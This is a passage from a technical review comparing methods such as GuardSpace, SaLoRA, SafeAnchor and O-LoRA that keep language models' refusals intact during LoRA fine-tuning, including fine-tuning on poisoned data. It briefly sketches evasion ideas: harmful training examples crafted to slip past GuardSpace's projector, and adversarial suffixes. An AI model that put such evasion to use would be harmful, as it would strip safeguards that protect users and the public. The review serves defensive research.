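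GuardSpace takes longer to prepare than SaLoRA, though the two were timed on different hardware. Preparing Llama-2-7B-Chat took 17.45 minutes on one A800 GPU and used up to 57.91 gigabytes of memory. Three other models of 7 to 9 billion parameters took between 20 and 25 minutes on two GPUs. A developer does this only once for each aligned model, because neither the projector nor the starting adapter depends on the task. SaLoRA can also reuse its safety matrix across tasks, but it needs new starting values for each one.

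### What each part of GuardSpace contributes

Zhang and colleagues tested the starting values and the projector separately on two models and two tasks, with 10% harmful data. Each cell shows the harmful score followed by the task accuracy.

| Version | Llama-2, GSM8K | Llama-2, AG News | Mistral, GSM8K | Mistral, AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 56.0%, 23.8% | 17.6%, 64.7% | 60.0%, 40.6% | 54.8%, 87.1% |
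| Projector only | 5.2%, 26.2% | 6.0%, 67.3% | 14.8%, 43.6% | 16.4%, 86.6% |
| Starting values only | 52.0%, 28.6% | 58.8%, 91.7% | 61.6%, 50.8% | 57.6%, 90.2% |
| Both | 3.6%, 28.0% | 2.4%, 85.6% | 12.4%, 49.0% | 11.6%, 88.3% |

The projector provides nearly all the safety. On its own, it reduces the harmful score by roughly two thirds or more in every setting. Training only the "safety-irrelevant" components, without the projector, does not protect the model. On AG News, the starting values alone raise Llama-2's harmful score from 17.6% to 58.8%.

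Adding the starting values to the projector lowers the harmful score by a further 1.6 to 4.8 points. They improve task accuracy more, by 5.4 points for Mistral on GSM8K. The apparent gain of 18.3 points for Llama-2 on AG News is less reliable. The ordinary adapter's accuracy on this task is listed here as 64.7% but as 84.3% in the paper's main results, so at least one figure in the column is probably wrong.

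Some of the accuracy gain may also come from the adapter's size. The ordinary adapter had rank 8, whereas GuardSpace initializes an adapter of rank 128, which has 16 times as many trainable parameters in each matrix. Comparing ordinary initialization with GuardSpace's at rank 128 would separate the effect of initialization from that of size.

*Put the Space of LoRA Initialization to the Extreme* (2025) proposes LoRA-Null, which aims to reduce forgetting by taking the adapter's starting values from the null space of the model's activations on general knowledge. One version then trains both A and B, so a good starting point is not enough to keep A in the null space. The other version freezes A. If every row of A is perpendicular to the recorded inputs, AX = 0, so BAX = 0 for any B. Freezing A therefore has the same effect as GuardSpace's projector, but leaves only half the adapter trainable.

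Zhang and colleagues also replaced their null-space projector with a random one. With the null-space projector, the attack success rate on HEx-PHI stayed near its minimum for all ten epochs. Without a projector, it rose above 20% after about seven epochs, and with the random projector, it was close to 100% from the start. They take this as evidence that the null space itself protects the model and that a random restriction would not.

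The random result is strange, though, because a random projector still restricts the adapter and so should not do much more damage than having no projector. Perhaps the random matrix was not a true projector and enlarged the adapter's inputs, which could have broken the model. A broken model can look unsafe to a safety judge. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that the judge Llama Guard marked many incoherent one-character answers as unsafe, and a judge that searches for refusal phrases would find none in such text. A better control would use a random projector that keeps the same number of dimensions and check that the model still writes coherent answers.

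Harmful scores stayed low at adapter ranks from 128 to 512 but rose sharply at 1,024. Zhang and colleagues suggest that at this rank the adapter starts to include components that matter for safety. But deleting 1,024 components had barely affected refusals in their earlier test. Rank also would not matter if P completely removed the inputs from harmful prompts, since BAPX would be zero for an adapter of any size. More likely, some of these inputs pass through the projector, and a larger adapter has more capacity to change the layer's output in response.

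### Protected outputs and protected inputs

The two formulas for the net change differ mainly in the position of the fixed matrix, which is on the left in SaLoRA and on the right in GuardSpace.

| | SaLoRA | GuardSpace |
|---|---|---|
| Net change to the weights | C(BA − B₀A₀) | (BA − B₀A₀)P |
| What stays the same in one layer | 32 directions of the output, for every input | The whole output, for inputs that P removes |
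| Data for the subspace | Harmful prompts with safe answers | Harmful prompts |
| Data for the starting adapter | Task examples | Harmful prompts |
| Exactness in one layer | Exact for the chosen directions | Exact only with a cut-off of zero |

SaLoRA's adapter cannot write to the protected directions on any prompt, including harmful prompts that were not used to build the subspace. But it can still change the output in the other 4,064 of 4,096 directions, even on the prompts that were used. Changes in earlier layers can also shift the protected features, though the probe results suggest that these shifts are small in practice.

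GuardSpace also covers the rest of the output, and in the ideal case its protection carries through all the layers. Its weakness is that the inputs it records may not cover the model's answers. Zhang and colleagues describe recording inputs from the harmful prompts but do not mention the answers, while Li and colleagues include both. If GuardSpace uses prompts alone, it most directly protects the choice of the answer's first word, because the model makes that choice at the last token of the prompt. Later words produce their own inputs, which may lie partly outside the recorded set.

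The side of the constraint also affects what the adapter can learn from harmful examples in the training data. Let X be a layer's inputs on such an example, and D the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The gradient with respect to the product BA is

D(PX)ᵀ in GuardSpace, and CDXᵀ in SaLoRA

If the example resembles the recorded prompts, PX is close to zero, and so is GuardSpace's gradient. The projector therefore stops the adapter both from changing the response to harmful prompts and from learning from them. In SaLoRA, the gradient vanishes only if D lies entirely within the 32 protected directions. Otherwise, a harmful example can train the adapter through the remaining 4,064 directions. Lee and colleagues observed this kind of compensation when they froze whole layers.

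By this reasoning, GuardSpace should resist poisoned data better. Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with this: GuardSpace's harmful score on GSM8K was 2.8% with clean data and 2.4% with 20% harmful data. Li and colleagues fine-tuned only on harmless data, so their experiments support SaLoRA as a precaution against accidental damage but provide little evidence about its resistance to a malicious customer. An attacker who knew about GuardSpace's projector could try to write harmful examples whose inputs differ from the recorded ones. The gradient would then no longer be close to zero.

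Both methods sometimes made a model safer than it was before fine-tuning, which preserving its original safety behaviour cannot explain on its own. Mistral-7B-Instruct's harmful rate fell from 47.8% to 31.7% after SaLoRA fine-tuning on Alpaca at rank 16. Li and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may weaken other features, making the safety features relatively stronger. GuardSpace lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's average harmful score across four tasks from 4.4% to 2.7%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the projector limiting the adapter's effect on harmful inputs, but that would only explain why the score didn't rise. Behaviour on harmful prompts evidently also depends on changes that neither constraint blocks, and these changes may not always improve safety.

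### How far the protection reaches beyond the prompts used

A developer can collect only a small sample of the harmful requests a model might receive, so the subspace has to work for requests outside that sample. Li and colleagues mainly tested SaLoRA on the 30% of AdvBench that they had not used to build it. On JailbreakBench, a separate collection, the harmful rate for Llama-2-7B-Chat was 3% with SaLoRA, using 32 protected directions and the default starting values, and 37% with an ordinary adapter.

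They also appended a 128-token adversarial suffix, optimised to make models comply, to the AdvBench prompts. SaLoRA's version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct remained about as safe as the original. The result is encouraging, but the test was not very demanding because Li and colleagues optimised the suffix on two other models, Vicuna and Llama-2. A suffix optimised against the SaLoRA model itself would be a harder test.

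Zhang and colleagues took their main test prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset they did not use to build the projector. Building the projector from AdvBench, OR-Bench, their default set or a mixture of the three made only a mild difference. The number of prompts mattered more. The harmful score on GSM8K fell from 24.8% with 120 prompts to 4.4% with 220, then changed little as they added more, up to 520. Task accuracy stayed between 26.8% and 28.2% throughout.

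The results on three other sets of harmful prompts are mostly good. Each figure is the harmful score for Llama-2-7B-Chat, before or after fine-tuning on GSM8K with harmful examples mixed in.

| Test prompts | Original model | Ordinary adapter | GuardSpace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench | 5.04% | 77.10% | 4.12% |
| HEx-PHI | 15.15% | 59.09% | 18.79% |
| ToxiGen | 0.66% | 34.77% | 2.32% |

GuardSpace did not fully preserve the original behaviour on HEx-PHI and ToxiGen, but it prevented most of the damage.

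In a stricter test, Zhang and colleagues built the projector from 520 ToxiGen prompts about gender and sexuality, race and nationality, and religion, then tested it on 340 prompts about disability. The harmful score was 0.59%, the same as the original model's, compared with 34.41% for an ordinary adapter. They describe the two sets as semantically disjoint because the average cosine similarity between their text embeddings was 0.26, but that figure is hard to interpret without the similarity within each set. All the prompts concern hostility towards groups of people, so the test shows that the protection transfers from some target groups to another, but not that it transfers from hate speech to other harms, such as instructions for making weapons.

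Fine-tuning with GuardSpace also moves the model's internal representations of harmful prompts less than fine-tuning with an ordinary adapter. On 180 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, the average distance from the original representations was 1.74 with GuardSpace and 9.71 with an ordinary adapter. The same measurement on harmless prompts would be useful, because if their representations moved just as little, the projector would be limiting the adapter in general rather than preserving the representations of harmful prompts in particular.

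The subspaces in both methods may capture general language processing as well as safety behavior. Harmful prompts consist mostly of ordinary words and grammar, and neither method compares them with harmless prompts when it builds its subspace. The strongest directions on harmful prompts therefore probably include many that the model uses for all text. This would explain why removing 32 directions made SaLoRA's task training harder, and why GuardSpace preserved general knowledge unrelated to its safety prompts. After fine-tuning on SST-2, Llama-2's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, was 45.79% with GuardSpace and 42.50% with an ordinary adapter, compared with 46.07% before fine-tuning.

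This overlap fits the view of Ponkshe and colleagues that safety is highly entangled with a model's general learning. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) describes an activation-based approach that removes the shared part. It computes a second subspace for useful abilities and projects the safety subspace onto the null space of that second subspace, which leaves a more safety-specific part. Doing this in SaLoRA or GuardSpace could give the adapter more room to learn its task, but it might also weaken the defence, because the shared directions may be why a few hundred prompts protect against so many others.

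Building the subspace from a few hundred harmless prompts instead would show how much the harmful content matters. If the harmful score stayed as low, the protection would come mainly from keeping the model's general language processing stable. A developer would then not need harmful prompts, but would have less reason to expect protection for requests in another language or in code, where the model's activations could be quite different.

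## Orthogonal adapters borrowed from continual learning

SaLoRA and GuardSpace find the directions to protect by recording activations on harmful prompts. Continual learning offers other ways to find them, because researchers in that field have long studied a similar problem, catastrophic forgetting. A neural network that learns a second task often gets much worse at the first. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani et al., 2025) treats the loss of refusals as a case of this, with safety training as the first task and the customer's data as the second. If the data include harmful examples, the second task also contradicts the first, which is a separate problem from forgetting.

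A short calculation explains why the direction of the second update matters. Let θ be the weights after safety training, δ a later change to them, and L_safe the loss on safety examples. For a small change,

L_safe(θ + δ) ≈ L_safe(θ) + gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ

where g is the gradient of L_safe and H is its matrix of second derivatives, or curvature. If δ is perpendicular to g, the middle term is zero. In a well-trained model, however, g is already close to zero, so the last term matters more, and δ should avoid the directions in which the curvature is high. The methods below therefore protect either the directions that the first task's training used or the directions of high curvature, which they estimate with the Fisher information matrix.

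### O-LoRA's penalty on overlap

One could store the gradients of every earlier task and keep new updates perpendicular to them, but this takes far too much memory for a large model. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, proposed a cheaper substitute called O-LoRA. They assume that a trained adapter already shows which directions its task used. Each new task gets its own adapter, the earlier adapters stay frozen, and the loss for task t becomes

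L_task + λ Σ_{i<t} ‖B_iᵀB_t‖_F²

The entries of B_iᵀB_t are inner products between the columns of an old B and those of the new one, so the penalty is zero when every new column is perpendicular to every old column. If the first adapter carried the safety training, O-LoRA would be a soft constraint to keep later updates outside the safety subspace.

The method worked well on the tasks it was designed for. Wang and colleagues trained T5-large, an older language model, on text-classification tasks one after another. With separate adapters, adding the penalty raised average accuracy at the end of training from 66.4% to 75.8%. On a longer sequence of 15 tasks, it raised accuracy from 61.2% to 69.6%. Both comparisons change only the penalty, so they are good evidence that it helps.

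Another of their tests is closer to the safety problem because it measures a general ability. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on Alpaca and then on a sequence of classification tasks. Its accuracy on MMLU, where random guessing would give 25%, fell from 37.5% to 28.6% without the penalty, but only to 33.6% with it.

A low penalty doesn't prove that the two subspaces are separate, because the penalty depends on the scale of B_t. Dividing B_t by 10 and multiplying A_t by 10 leaves the product B_tA_t unchanged but makes the penalty 100 times smaller. Checking whether the subspaces are separate requires measuring their overlap after scaling the directions to length one.

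### Separating outputs or separating inputs

Papers on these methods use the letters A and B inconsistently. Wang and colleagues write the update as AB, so their A is the output factor, which is B in the notation used here. *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (Cao and Wu, 2025) writes it as BA and states O-LoRA's rule as B_iᵀB_t = 0, which is the same constraint. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) adapts O-LoRA but uses a different constraint, penalising A_iA_tᵀ, where A is the input factor.

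Suppose B₁ᵀB₂ = 0. Then

ΔW₁ᵀΔW₂ = A₁ᵀB₁ᵀB₂A₂ = 0

so whatever the inputs, the outputs that the two adapters add are perpendicular. If instead A₁A₂ᵀ = 0, then

ΔW₁ΔW₂ᵀ = B₁A₁A₂ᵀB₂ᵀ = 0

so the adapters respond to perpendicular parts of the input, but may add to the same output directions.

Suppose the old adapter is ΔW₁ = [[1, 0], [0, 0]], which responds to the first input and adds to the first output. A new adapter with separate outputs could be [[0, 0], [1, 0]]. On the old task's input (1, 0), the old adapter adds (1, 0) and the new one adds (0, 1). The new adapter doesn't change the first output, but it still changes the layer's response to the old task. A new adapter with separate inputs could be [[0, 1], [0, 0]]. It adds nothing on the input (1, 0), but on (0, 1) it adds to the first output, which the old adapter also uses.

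Separating the input factors doesn't guarantee that the new adapter leaves the old task's outputs unchanged, though. If the old task's input were (1, 1), the new adapter with separate inputs would still add (1, 0) to the output. The rows of A₁ only show which part of the input the old adapter used, and the inputs themselves may have components outside that part.

The usual initialization, also the default in Hugging Face's adapter library, makes the input factor A even less informative. B starts at zero, so its columns come entirely from training, but A starts with random values that its rows partly retain. Keeping a new A orthogonal to an old one may therefore mostly separate two sets of random numbers.

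InfLoRA avoids this by using the old inputs themselves. Liang and Li (2024), in *InfLoRA*, choose the input factor before training and then freeze it:

1. Record the layer's inputs on the new task, X_new.
2. Remove the part that lies in the old tasks' inputs. If the perpendicular unit columns of M span those inputs, this gives X_new − MMᵀX_new.
3. Take the top r singular directions of the result as the rows of A.
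4. Start B at zero and train only B.

Since AM = 0, the adapter ignores every input in the span of M, just as in the version of LoRA-Null that freezes A. Liang and Li also show what the adapter can still learn. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the whole weight matrix and η is the learning rate, one gradient step on B changes the weights by

−ηGAᵀA

Because the rows of A are perpendicular and have length one, AᵀA is a projector. Training B is therefore the same as fine-tuning the full weight matrix within the subspace A defines. The second step keeps that subspace away from the old tasks, and the third makes it useful for the new one.

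Liang and Li tested InfLoRA on image classification, not on refusals. To use it for safety, a developer could build M from the inputs that harmful prompts produce. The result would resemble that version of LoRA-Null, but with harmful prompts in place of general knowledge.

### The missing safety adapter

O-LoRA needs an adapter for the first task, which here is safety training, but a released chat model doesn't come with one. The vendor usually changed all the weights during that training and published only the final model. Anyone who wants to keep a new adapter orthogonal to a safety adapter therefore has to construct the safety adapter first.

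A developer who has the base model can truncate V and use its top r output-side singular vectors, the columns of U_r, in place of the old B. The penalty becomes λ‖U_rᵀB‖_F². This is the reverse of AsFT's penalty, and it discourages the adapter from undoing the strongest changes that safety training made. However, V has an effective rank of about 700, so protecting only 8 or 16 directions would leave most of the alignment changes unprotected.

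Another option is to train a safety adapter on refusals. This is natural for a provider aligning a base model, who can do the alignment with an adapter. It is harder with a finished chat model because the model already refuses, so the loss on refusals is small. The adapter may then mainly learn the wording of the new examples instead of the weights that produce refusals.

The remaining option is to skip the adapter and estimate the curvature, which requires safety examples but no base model. SafeAnchor and AlignGuard-LoRA both do this with the Fisher information matrix, but compute it from different data.

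### SafeAnchor

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, address a model that a developer fine-tunes for several domains in a row, such as medicine, law and then programming. Each round can weaken refusals further. The method, posted in April 2026, works as follows:

1. Collect 500 safety examples, which include harmful prompts with refusals and harmless prompts with helpful answers.
2. For each layer, put all the entries of B and A into one long vector. Compute the gradient g of the log-probability of each example's answer with respect to that vector, and average the products ggᵀ to estimate the Fisher matrix.
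3. Take the eigenvectors that account for 90% of the total of the eigenvalues. They are the safety subspace, with projector P.
4. During training, replace the task gradient g_task with (I − P)g_task. In layers where the Fisher matrix is small, leave in part of the removed component.
5. Add an anchor loss, which penalises changes in the model's output probabilities on the safety examples. Its gradient skips the projection, because it is supposed to act on the safety directions.
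6. After each domain, test the model on 200 other harmful prompts. If refusals fall more than 5% below the original level, train for 200 more steps on a mixture of safety and domain examples.
7. Compute the safety directions again, combine them with the old ones, and keep the strongest for the next domain.

The last step is there because the directions that matter may drift as the model changes.

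Guo, Wu and Yiu trained rank-16 adapters on 5,000 examples from each of the three domains. Their safety score is the average of three percentages: refusals of harmful prompts, truthfulness, and 100 minus a measure of social bias. They also tested plain O-LoRA; elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to individual weights according to their Fisher values; and SafeGrad, which removes the part of the task gradient that conflicts with alignment. The table gives averages over five runs with Llama-2-7B-Chat.

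| Method | Safety score | Domain score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| Ordinary adapter | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| O-LoRA | 48.7 | 60.1 |
| EWC | 52.1 | 59.4 |
| Safe LoRA after each domain | 61.3 | 57.8 |
| 10% safety examples in the data | 64.8 | 60.9 |
| SafeGrad | 67.4 | 59.2 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 |

O-LoRA recovered only about a tenth of the lost safety, which is not surprising because it kept the three domains separate from each other and had no safety adapter to avoid. Separating tasks is therefore not enough to protect refusals, but this experiment didn't test O-LoRA with a good safety adapter as its first task.

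SafeAnchor did far better. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, its safety score was 82.6, compared with 39.2 for an ordinary adapter and 88.7 before fine-tuning. Guo, Wu and Yiu also added finance and science to the Llama-2 sequence. After all five domains, the safety score was 81.6 with SafeAnchor and 24.9 with an ordinary adapter.

Most of the benefit comes from the projection. Strict projection alone, without the anchor loss, the safety check or the relaxation in step 4, raised the safety score from 43.6 to 79.6 and lowered the domain score from 62.7 to 58.3. The safety subspace has only about eight directions per layer, while the adapter on a single query matrix has 131,072 parameters. Removing eight random directions would hardly affect training, so a smaller update cannot easily explain this result. If the result can be reproduced, it is much stronger evidence that direction matters than anything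 in the AsFT experiments. The ablations do not include a run with eight random directions removed, which would have been an easy way to confirm this.

Some results fit the explanation less well. The safety score rose from 79.6 to 82.4 with the relaxation, even though letting part of the gradient back into the safety subspace should make the model less safe. Strict projection may have pushed harmful changes into other directions, or the subspace may contain much that has little to do with safety, since the examples used to construct it include helpful answers to harmless prompts.

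The safety check is also hard to follow. The threshold for extra training is 86.83, which is 95% of the original model's combined score of 91.4, but the check measures only refusals. If the two measures were the same, the final average could not be 85.2, because every run supposedly finished above the threshold.

A more basic difficulty comes from working with the entries of B and A instead of the weights. For an input x, let D be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The adapter's gradients are

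D(Ax)ᵀ for B, and BᵀDxᵀ for A

B usually starts at zero, so the gradient for A is initially zero on every safety example. The first safety subspace therefore contains only directions in B, and the projection doesn't restrict A.

Suppose a harmful prompt produces the input (1, 0), A starts as the identity matrix, and the direction to protect is the layer's first output. The gradient for the first row of B is proportional to (1, 0), so the rule keeps the first entry of that row at zero. The row can still become (0, 1), which has no effect on this input as long as A stays the same. But if training changes A to [[1, 0], [0.5, 1]], which the rule also allows, then Ax = (1, 0.5) and the first output changes by 0.5.

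Starting a new domain with a new random A also changes which weight update each direction in B produces, so directions saved from the previous adapter may block the wrong updates. InfLoRA avoids this problem within a task because it keeps A frozen.

### AlignGuard-LoRA

AlignGuard-LoRA also starts from a Fisher matrix but uses penalties instead of projected gradients. Das, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, take the m eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues as the columns of U_m and split the update in two:

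ΔW_A = U_mU_mᵀΔW and ΔW_T = (I − U_mU_mᵀ)ΔW

They call the first part alignment-critical and the second task-specific. The loss is then

L_task + λ_A‖F^½ΔW_A‖_F² + λ_T‖H^½ΔW_T‖_F² + λ_NC E_collision

The second term uses the Fisher matrix F to penalize changes more heavily in more sensitive directions. A change of 0.5 adds a penalty of 2.25 in a direction with a Fisher value of 9, but 0.25 in a direction with a value of 1. In the third term, the optional weighting matrix H keeps task learning stable. The last term penalizes interference between the two parts.

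The collision term combines a measure of coordinate overlap with a measure of geometric separation. The two parts it compares are perpendicular by construction, so a measure that depended only on the angle between them would never change. Their coordinate overlap can still vary, because perpendicular vectors can use the same coordinates, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) do.

The data chosen for F is the weakest part of the method. SafeAnchor computes its Fisher matrix from safety examples, whereas Das and colleagues define theirs with the gradient of the task loss. Its largest eigenvalues therefore correspond to the directions that matter most for the task, which need not be the directions behind refusals. To justify the choice, Das and colleagues projected adapter updates onto the eigenvectors and found that even small components along the most sensitive ones made refusals much less accurate. This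 suggests that these directions affect both the task and refusals, in which case penalising updates along them should also slow learning.

Das and colleagues tested refusals with DriftCheck, their own collection of 5,000 harmless and 5,000 harmful prompts. They report that AlignGuard-LoRA reduced the loss of alignment by up to 50% across ten tasks, while task performance stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. They compared the method only with an ordinary adapter and full fine-tuning, on one Llama 3 model. They also used DriftCheck both to justify the protected directions and to measure the outcome. In the ablation, they added the penalties one at a time but reported task scores rather than refusals, so it doesn't show which penalty protects refusals.

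They also claim that the method reduces forgetting of pretraining data. They fitted a curve to the pretraining loss after fine-tuning on each of 12 text collections, and part of their evidence is that the curve's average error on scientific papers fell from 0.48 to 0.31. But that error measures how well the curve fits the results, not how much the model forgot.

Das and colleagues acknowledge that AlignGuard-LoRA is sensitive to its settings, including the penalty weights and m. They add that splitting an update into a safety part and a task part may work poorly in fields such as law and medicine, where being useful and being careful depend on each other.

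### Penalties, fixed factors and projected gradients

O-LoRA and AlignGuard-LoRA encourage orthogonality with soft penalties, which are simple to add but don't rule out overlap. InfLoRA imposes a hard constraint by using a fixed factor, so orthogonality holds after every optimiser step. SaLoRA's fixed matrix and OPLoRA's two projectors also impose hard constraints.

SafeAnchor projects the gradient instead. This is more flexible because a developer can relax the projection in some layers or update the subspace between domains without redesigning the adapter. With plain gradient descent, the constraint also holds exactly for updates to the entries of B and A, because each step is a multiple of the projected gradient and so the sum of the steps stays in the permitted subspace.

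Adam breaks this argument. It keeps a running average m of the gradients and a running average v of their squares, computed separately for each coordinate. Leaving out some minor corrections, the step is

−η m / √v

with the division also done coordinate by coordinate. If every gradient is perpendicular to the protected directions, so is m, because it is a weighted sum of those gradients. The division then stretches some coordinates more than others and changes the direction.

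Suppose the protected direction is (1, 10) and the projected gradient is (10, −1), which are perpendicular because their inner product is 10 − 10 = 0. On the first step, √v is proportional to the size of each coordinate, so Adam divides 10 by 10 and −1 by 1, and the step is proportional to (1, −1). The inner product of (1, −1) with (1, 10) is −9. About 40% of the step's squared length now lies along the protected direction, although the gradient had no component there.

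The problem disappears if each protected direction is a single coordinate, because a coordinate whose gradient is always zero gets a step of zero. A safety subspace almost never has this form. AdamW, the version most people use, adds weight decay, which shrinks every parameter at each step and so also changes the adapter along any protected direction where it already has a component.

The published algorithm for SafeAnchor shows a plain gradient step, but the settings list AdamW with weight decay. If the code projects the gradients and then passes them to AdamW, the updates are only approximately orthogonal to the safety subspace. The error can be large, as it was in the small test on Qwen2.5-0.5B described earlier. The simple remedy is to project after each optimiser step, as Shin and colleagues did.

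Leakage makes SafeAnchor's results harder to interpret, because the update that produced the good safety score may not have been orthogonal to the safety subspace. The results are still valid, since they measure the model's behaviour after training.

*Gated Integration of Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning of Language Models* (Liang and Li, 2025) introduces GainLoRA, which multiplies each new adapter by a number between 0 and 1. A small additional network computes this number from the prompt. GainLoRA applies its projection directly to the updates of this network, which keeps the number near 0 for prompts from old tasks, so the new adapter has little effect on them. A similar gate could turn off a customer's adapter when a harmful prompt arrives, and the model would then respond much as it did before fine-tuning. However, the developer could no longer add the adapter to the weights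 permanently, because its strength would depend on the prompt.

Alssum and colleagues tested a form of gradient projection that needs no fixed subspace. Average gradient episodic memory (A-GEM) stores safety examples and computes their gradient, g_safe, during training. If it conflicts with the gradient from the customer's data, meaning that their inner product is negative, A-GEM replaces the customer's gradient with

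g_user − (g_userᵀg_safe / ‖g_safe‖²) g_safe

The new gradient is perpendicular to g_safe. Alssum and colleagues state that this prevents the loss on the stored examples from rising, but that is true only for very small steps of plain gradient descent. With larger steps, the curvature of the loss can make it rise, and Adam changes the direction of the update, which may then no longer be perpendicular to g_safe.

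They compared A-GEM with five other continual-learning methods, not including O-LoRA, on three tasks and three model families that they had aligned themselves. The continual-learning methods gave lower attack success rates than ordinary fine-tuning with both benign and poisoned data. Dark experience replay (DER) did best, and it also did better than the existing safety defences in the comparison. DER stores harmful prompts with the safe model's raw output scores and trains the new model to reproduce those scores, without restricting the direction of updates. The study therefore supports treating lost refusals as forgetting, but its best result comes from rehearsing the old behaviour, not from keeping updates orthogonal to it.

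### Whether less overlap means less forgetting

O'Neill and colleagues tested the idea behind O-LoRA more directly in July 2026. They taught the language model Qwen3-4B 20 invented facts one after another, such as the melting behaviour of a fictional metal. For each fact, they added a new rank-16 adapter to two attention matrices in each layer and kept the earlier adapters frozen but active. They ran the sequence three times with O-LoRA's penalty on the input factors and three times without it. Then they asked the model questions that required it to apply the first 19 facts or combine them with other knowledge.

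| | Overlap between adapters | Correct answers about earlier facts |
|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 0.00760 | 44.4% |
| With the penalty | 0.00288 | 46.7% |

The overlap is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones. The penalty reduced the overlap by more than 60%, but accuracy rose by only 2.3 points, too little to establish an improvement with three runs. A simpler method, which merged each adapter into the weights before training the next, reached 45.6% accuracy.

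However, there was very little overlap to remove. Two random r-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space overlap by r/d on average on this measure. Qwen3-4B's attention matrices take 2,560 inputs, so the chance level is 16/2,560, or 0.00625, and the adapters trained without a penalty were barely above it. The experiment shows that overlap between input factors was not the main cause of forgetting here, but it can't show what a penalty would do for adapters that overlap heavily. It also doesn't test the output factors, which O-LoRA's original formula separates.

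The training data made a far bigger difference. When O'Neill and colleagues taught each fact by repeating one statement, the model answered only 1% of questions about earlier facts correctly at the end. With 24 varied examples per fact, it answered 46% correctly. In a further experiment, the data for the later facts mattered most. Using varied examples for these raised accuracy on an earlier fact by about 38 points, regardless of how the model had learned the earlier fact. Part of the effect may come from the size of the updates, since repeating one statement changed the weights more than varied examples did.

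N-LoRA, another continual learning method, by Cao and Wu, penalises the sum of the absolute values in the new update and so favours updates with few non-zero entries. The penalty does not depend on where the old adapters are, but N-LoRA still reached 78.8% on the benchmark where O-LoRA had reached 75.8%. A small, sparse update can avoid interference without any information about what to avoid, which is also a possible explanation for AsFT.

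Strict separation could even be harmful if the new task needs the same features as the old one. Wang, Han and colleagues found in *Soft Orthogonal Low-Rank Adaptation for Knowledge Sharing in Large Language Model Continual Learning* that better-performing models have stronger connections between tasks, and they argue for a softer orthogonality that lets tasks share knowledge. For example, a medical assistant needs much of the same knowledge to answer a question about drug doses and to recognise a request for a lethal dose.

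O'Neill and colleagues also found that, for facts the model had learned from repeated statements but could no longer use in any answer, a median of 69% of the original increase in the statement's log-probability remained. About 69% of the wrong answers contained material from a fact the model had learned later. Much of the old information seems to have survived, but newer answers had displaced it. This resembles Cao and colleagues' probe results for refusals and adds to the earlier concern that a stronger tendency to comply could outweigh safety features that a constraint has preserved.

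## Harmfulness and task results compared with one-shot projection

AsFT, SaLoRA and GuardSpace all produced safer models than Safe LoRA in the papers that introduced them. Results from outside tests are more mixed. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) compared several defences with their own method, chance-constrained fine-tuning. AsFT was about as safe as Safe LoRA, and SaLoRA was no safer than an ordinary adapter. The GuardSpace results below all come from its developers.

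Five sets of experiments include Safe LoRA alongside at least one constraint that acts during training. Their set-ups differ a good deal.

| Tests published with | Models | Fine-tuning data | Poison ratio | Harmful prompts and judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AsFT | Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2-7B, Gemma-2-9B | AG News, GSM8K, SST-2, AlpacaEval | 0 to 0.2 | Unseen harmful instructions, BeaverTails classifier |
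| SaLoRA | Llama-2-7B and 13B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B | Alpaca | 0 | 30% of AdvBench, Llama Guard 3 |
| GuardSpace | Llama-2-7B, Qwen-2-7B, Gemma-2-9B | AG News, GSM8K, SST-2 | 0 to 0.2 | BeaverTails prompts and classifier |
| CSULoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B | Instructions with precise constraints | 0.05 | AdvBench, list of refusal patterns |
| Chance-constrained fine-tuning | Qwen-3.5-4B and 9B, Llama-3.1-8B | AG News, GSM8K, SST-2 | 0.05 to 0.5 | 700 BeaverTails prompts, BeaverTails classifier |

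All the models are chat or instruction-tuned versions. Every test reports the share of responses the judge counts as harmful, not a score from 1 to 5.

### Poisoned data in the developers' own tests

Yang and colleagues varied the poison ratio on AG News, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and 1,000 training examples. Each cell gives the harmful score, then the task accuracy.

| Poison ratio | Ordinary adapter | Safe LoRA | AsFT |
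|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4%, 82.9% | 2.4%, 82.9% | 1.6%, 83.0% |
| 0.05 | 16.4%, 81.0% | 1.6%, 78.6% | 2.0%, 84.3% |
| 0.10 | 17.6%, 84.3% | 5.6%, 81.2% | 4.0%, 84.3% |
| 0.15 | 24.4%, 84.3% | 4.2%, 82.2% | 6.8%, 84.5% |
| 0.20 | 46.8%, 83.8% | 20.0%, 80.0% | 6.0%, 82.8% |
| Average | 21.52%, 83.26% | 6.76%, 80.98% | 4.08%, 83.78% |

AsFT has the lower average harmful score, but only because of the runs at a poison ratio of 0.20. Safe LoRA had the lower score at 0.05 and 0.15. Without the 0.20 runs, the averages would be 3.45% for Safe LoRA and 3.60% for AsFT.

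The other comparisons keep the poison ratio at 0.10 and each change one of the default settings, which are AG News, Llama-2-7B-Chat and 1,000 examples.

| What changes | Safe LoRA | AsFT |
|---|---|---|
| Task: SST-2 | 11.2%, 89.2% | 6.0%, 93.3% |
| Task: GSM8K | 36.0%, 23.6% | 14.4%, 26.0% |
| Task: AlpacaEval | 5.2%, 54.7% | 3.2%, 58.9% |
| Model: Llama-3-8B | 26.4%, 87.8% | 15.2%, 92.3% |
| Model: Qwen-2-7B | 8.4%, 85.5% | 5.2%, 87.9% |
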